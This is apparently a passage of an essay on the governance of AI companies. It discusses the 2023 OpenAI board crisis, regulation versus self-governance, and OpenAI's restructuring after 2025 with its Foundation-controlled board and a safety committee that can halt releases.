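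Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*, concluded that the rules have to come from outside the companies. The new board rejected their account of OpenAI but, as The Star reports, agreed that AI needs effective regulation. The dispute is therefore about what kind of regulation to adopt and whether it would work any better than self-governance. Lostri and colleagues concede that people who want faster progress "worry plausibly" about losing AI's benefits. Officials would also depend on the company for information, as the old board did, though a law, unlike OpenAI's bylaws, can penalize false answers.

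Others look for a remedy inside companies. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* dismisses both appointed directors and the "sluggish bureaucracy" of the state, and argues for corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity. November 2023 is a difficult case for that idea because the nearest thing to a vote that week was the employee letter, which overwhelmingly supported Altman. A more democratic system would have to give a say to people who did not own profit participation units.

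### OpenAI's structure since 2025

OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025 after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally obliged to pursue a stated mission as well as its owners' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds a 26% stake, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that this power comes from a special "Class N" share, so the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake.

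The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a power that would have been useful in 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under the agreement with California, the committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The old board's main power was to fire the chief executive. Blocking one release is a much smaller step, and employees are less likely to threaten to resign over it. But the committee has to know what the company is about to release. Altman or a deputy ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough, and the old directors complained that Altman gave them false information about this kind of review.

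The two boards have nearly the same members. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second separate director. Altman sits on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that for directors who sit on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

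The employees also still have a financial interest. They and the other owners now hold ordinary stock, with no cap on returns, and OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). If a future board tried to remove a chief executive whom investors liked, the staff would have at least as much to lose as in 2023. Dina's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026) reports that Murati, who did as much as anyone to defeat the old board, now argues that AI has too few structural checks.

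### Edwards' framing

Edwards' own view of these events is hard to establish. The words "board coup" in the headline of his overview and his quotation from Sutskever about the nonprofit's mission suggest a conflict between OpenAI's mission and its business, with the directors on the side of the mission. But that is an inference from a headline and a choice of quotation, and the two imply different judgments of the directors. "Coup" implies that they seized something that was not theirs, while Sutskever describes them as doing what they were appointed to do.

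The word wasn't distinctive, either. Employees had already used it, and so did the investor Ron Conway when he compared the firing to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. Editors often write headlines, so Edwards may not have chosen it. His sentence about the employee letter reports the demand and the numbers without taking a side. None of the writers who quoted him that week credits him with an opinion on whether the board was right or a proposal for how to govern an AI company.
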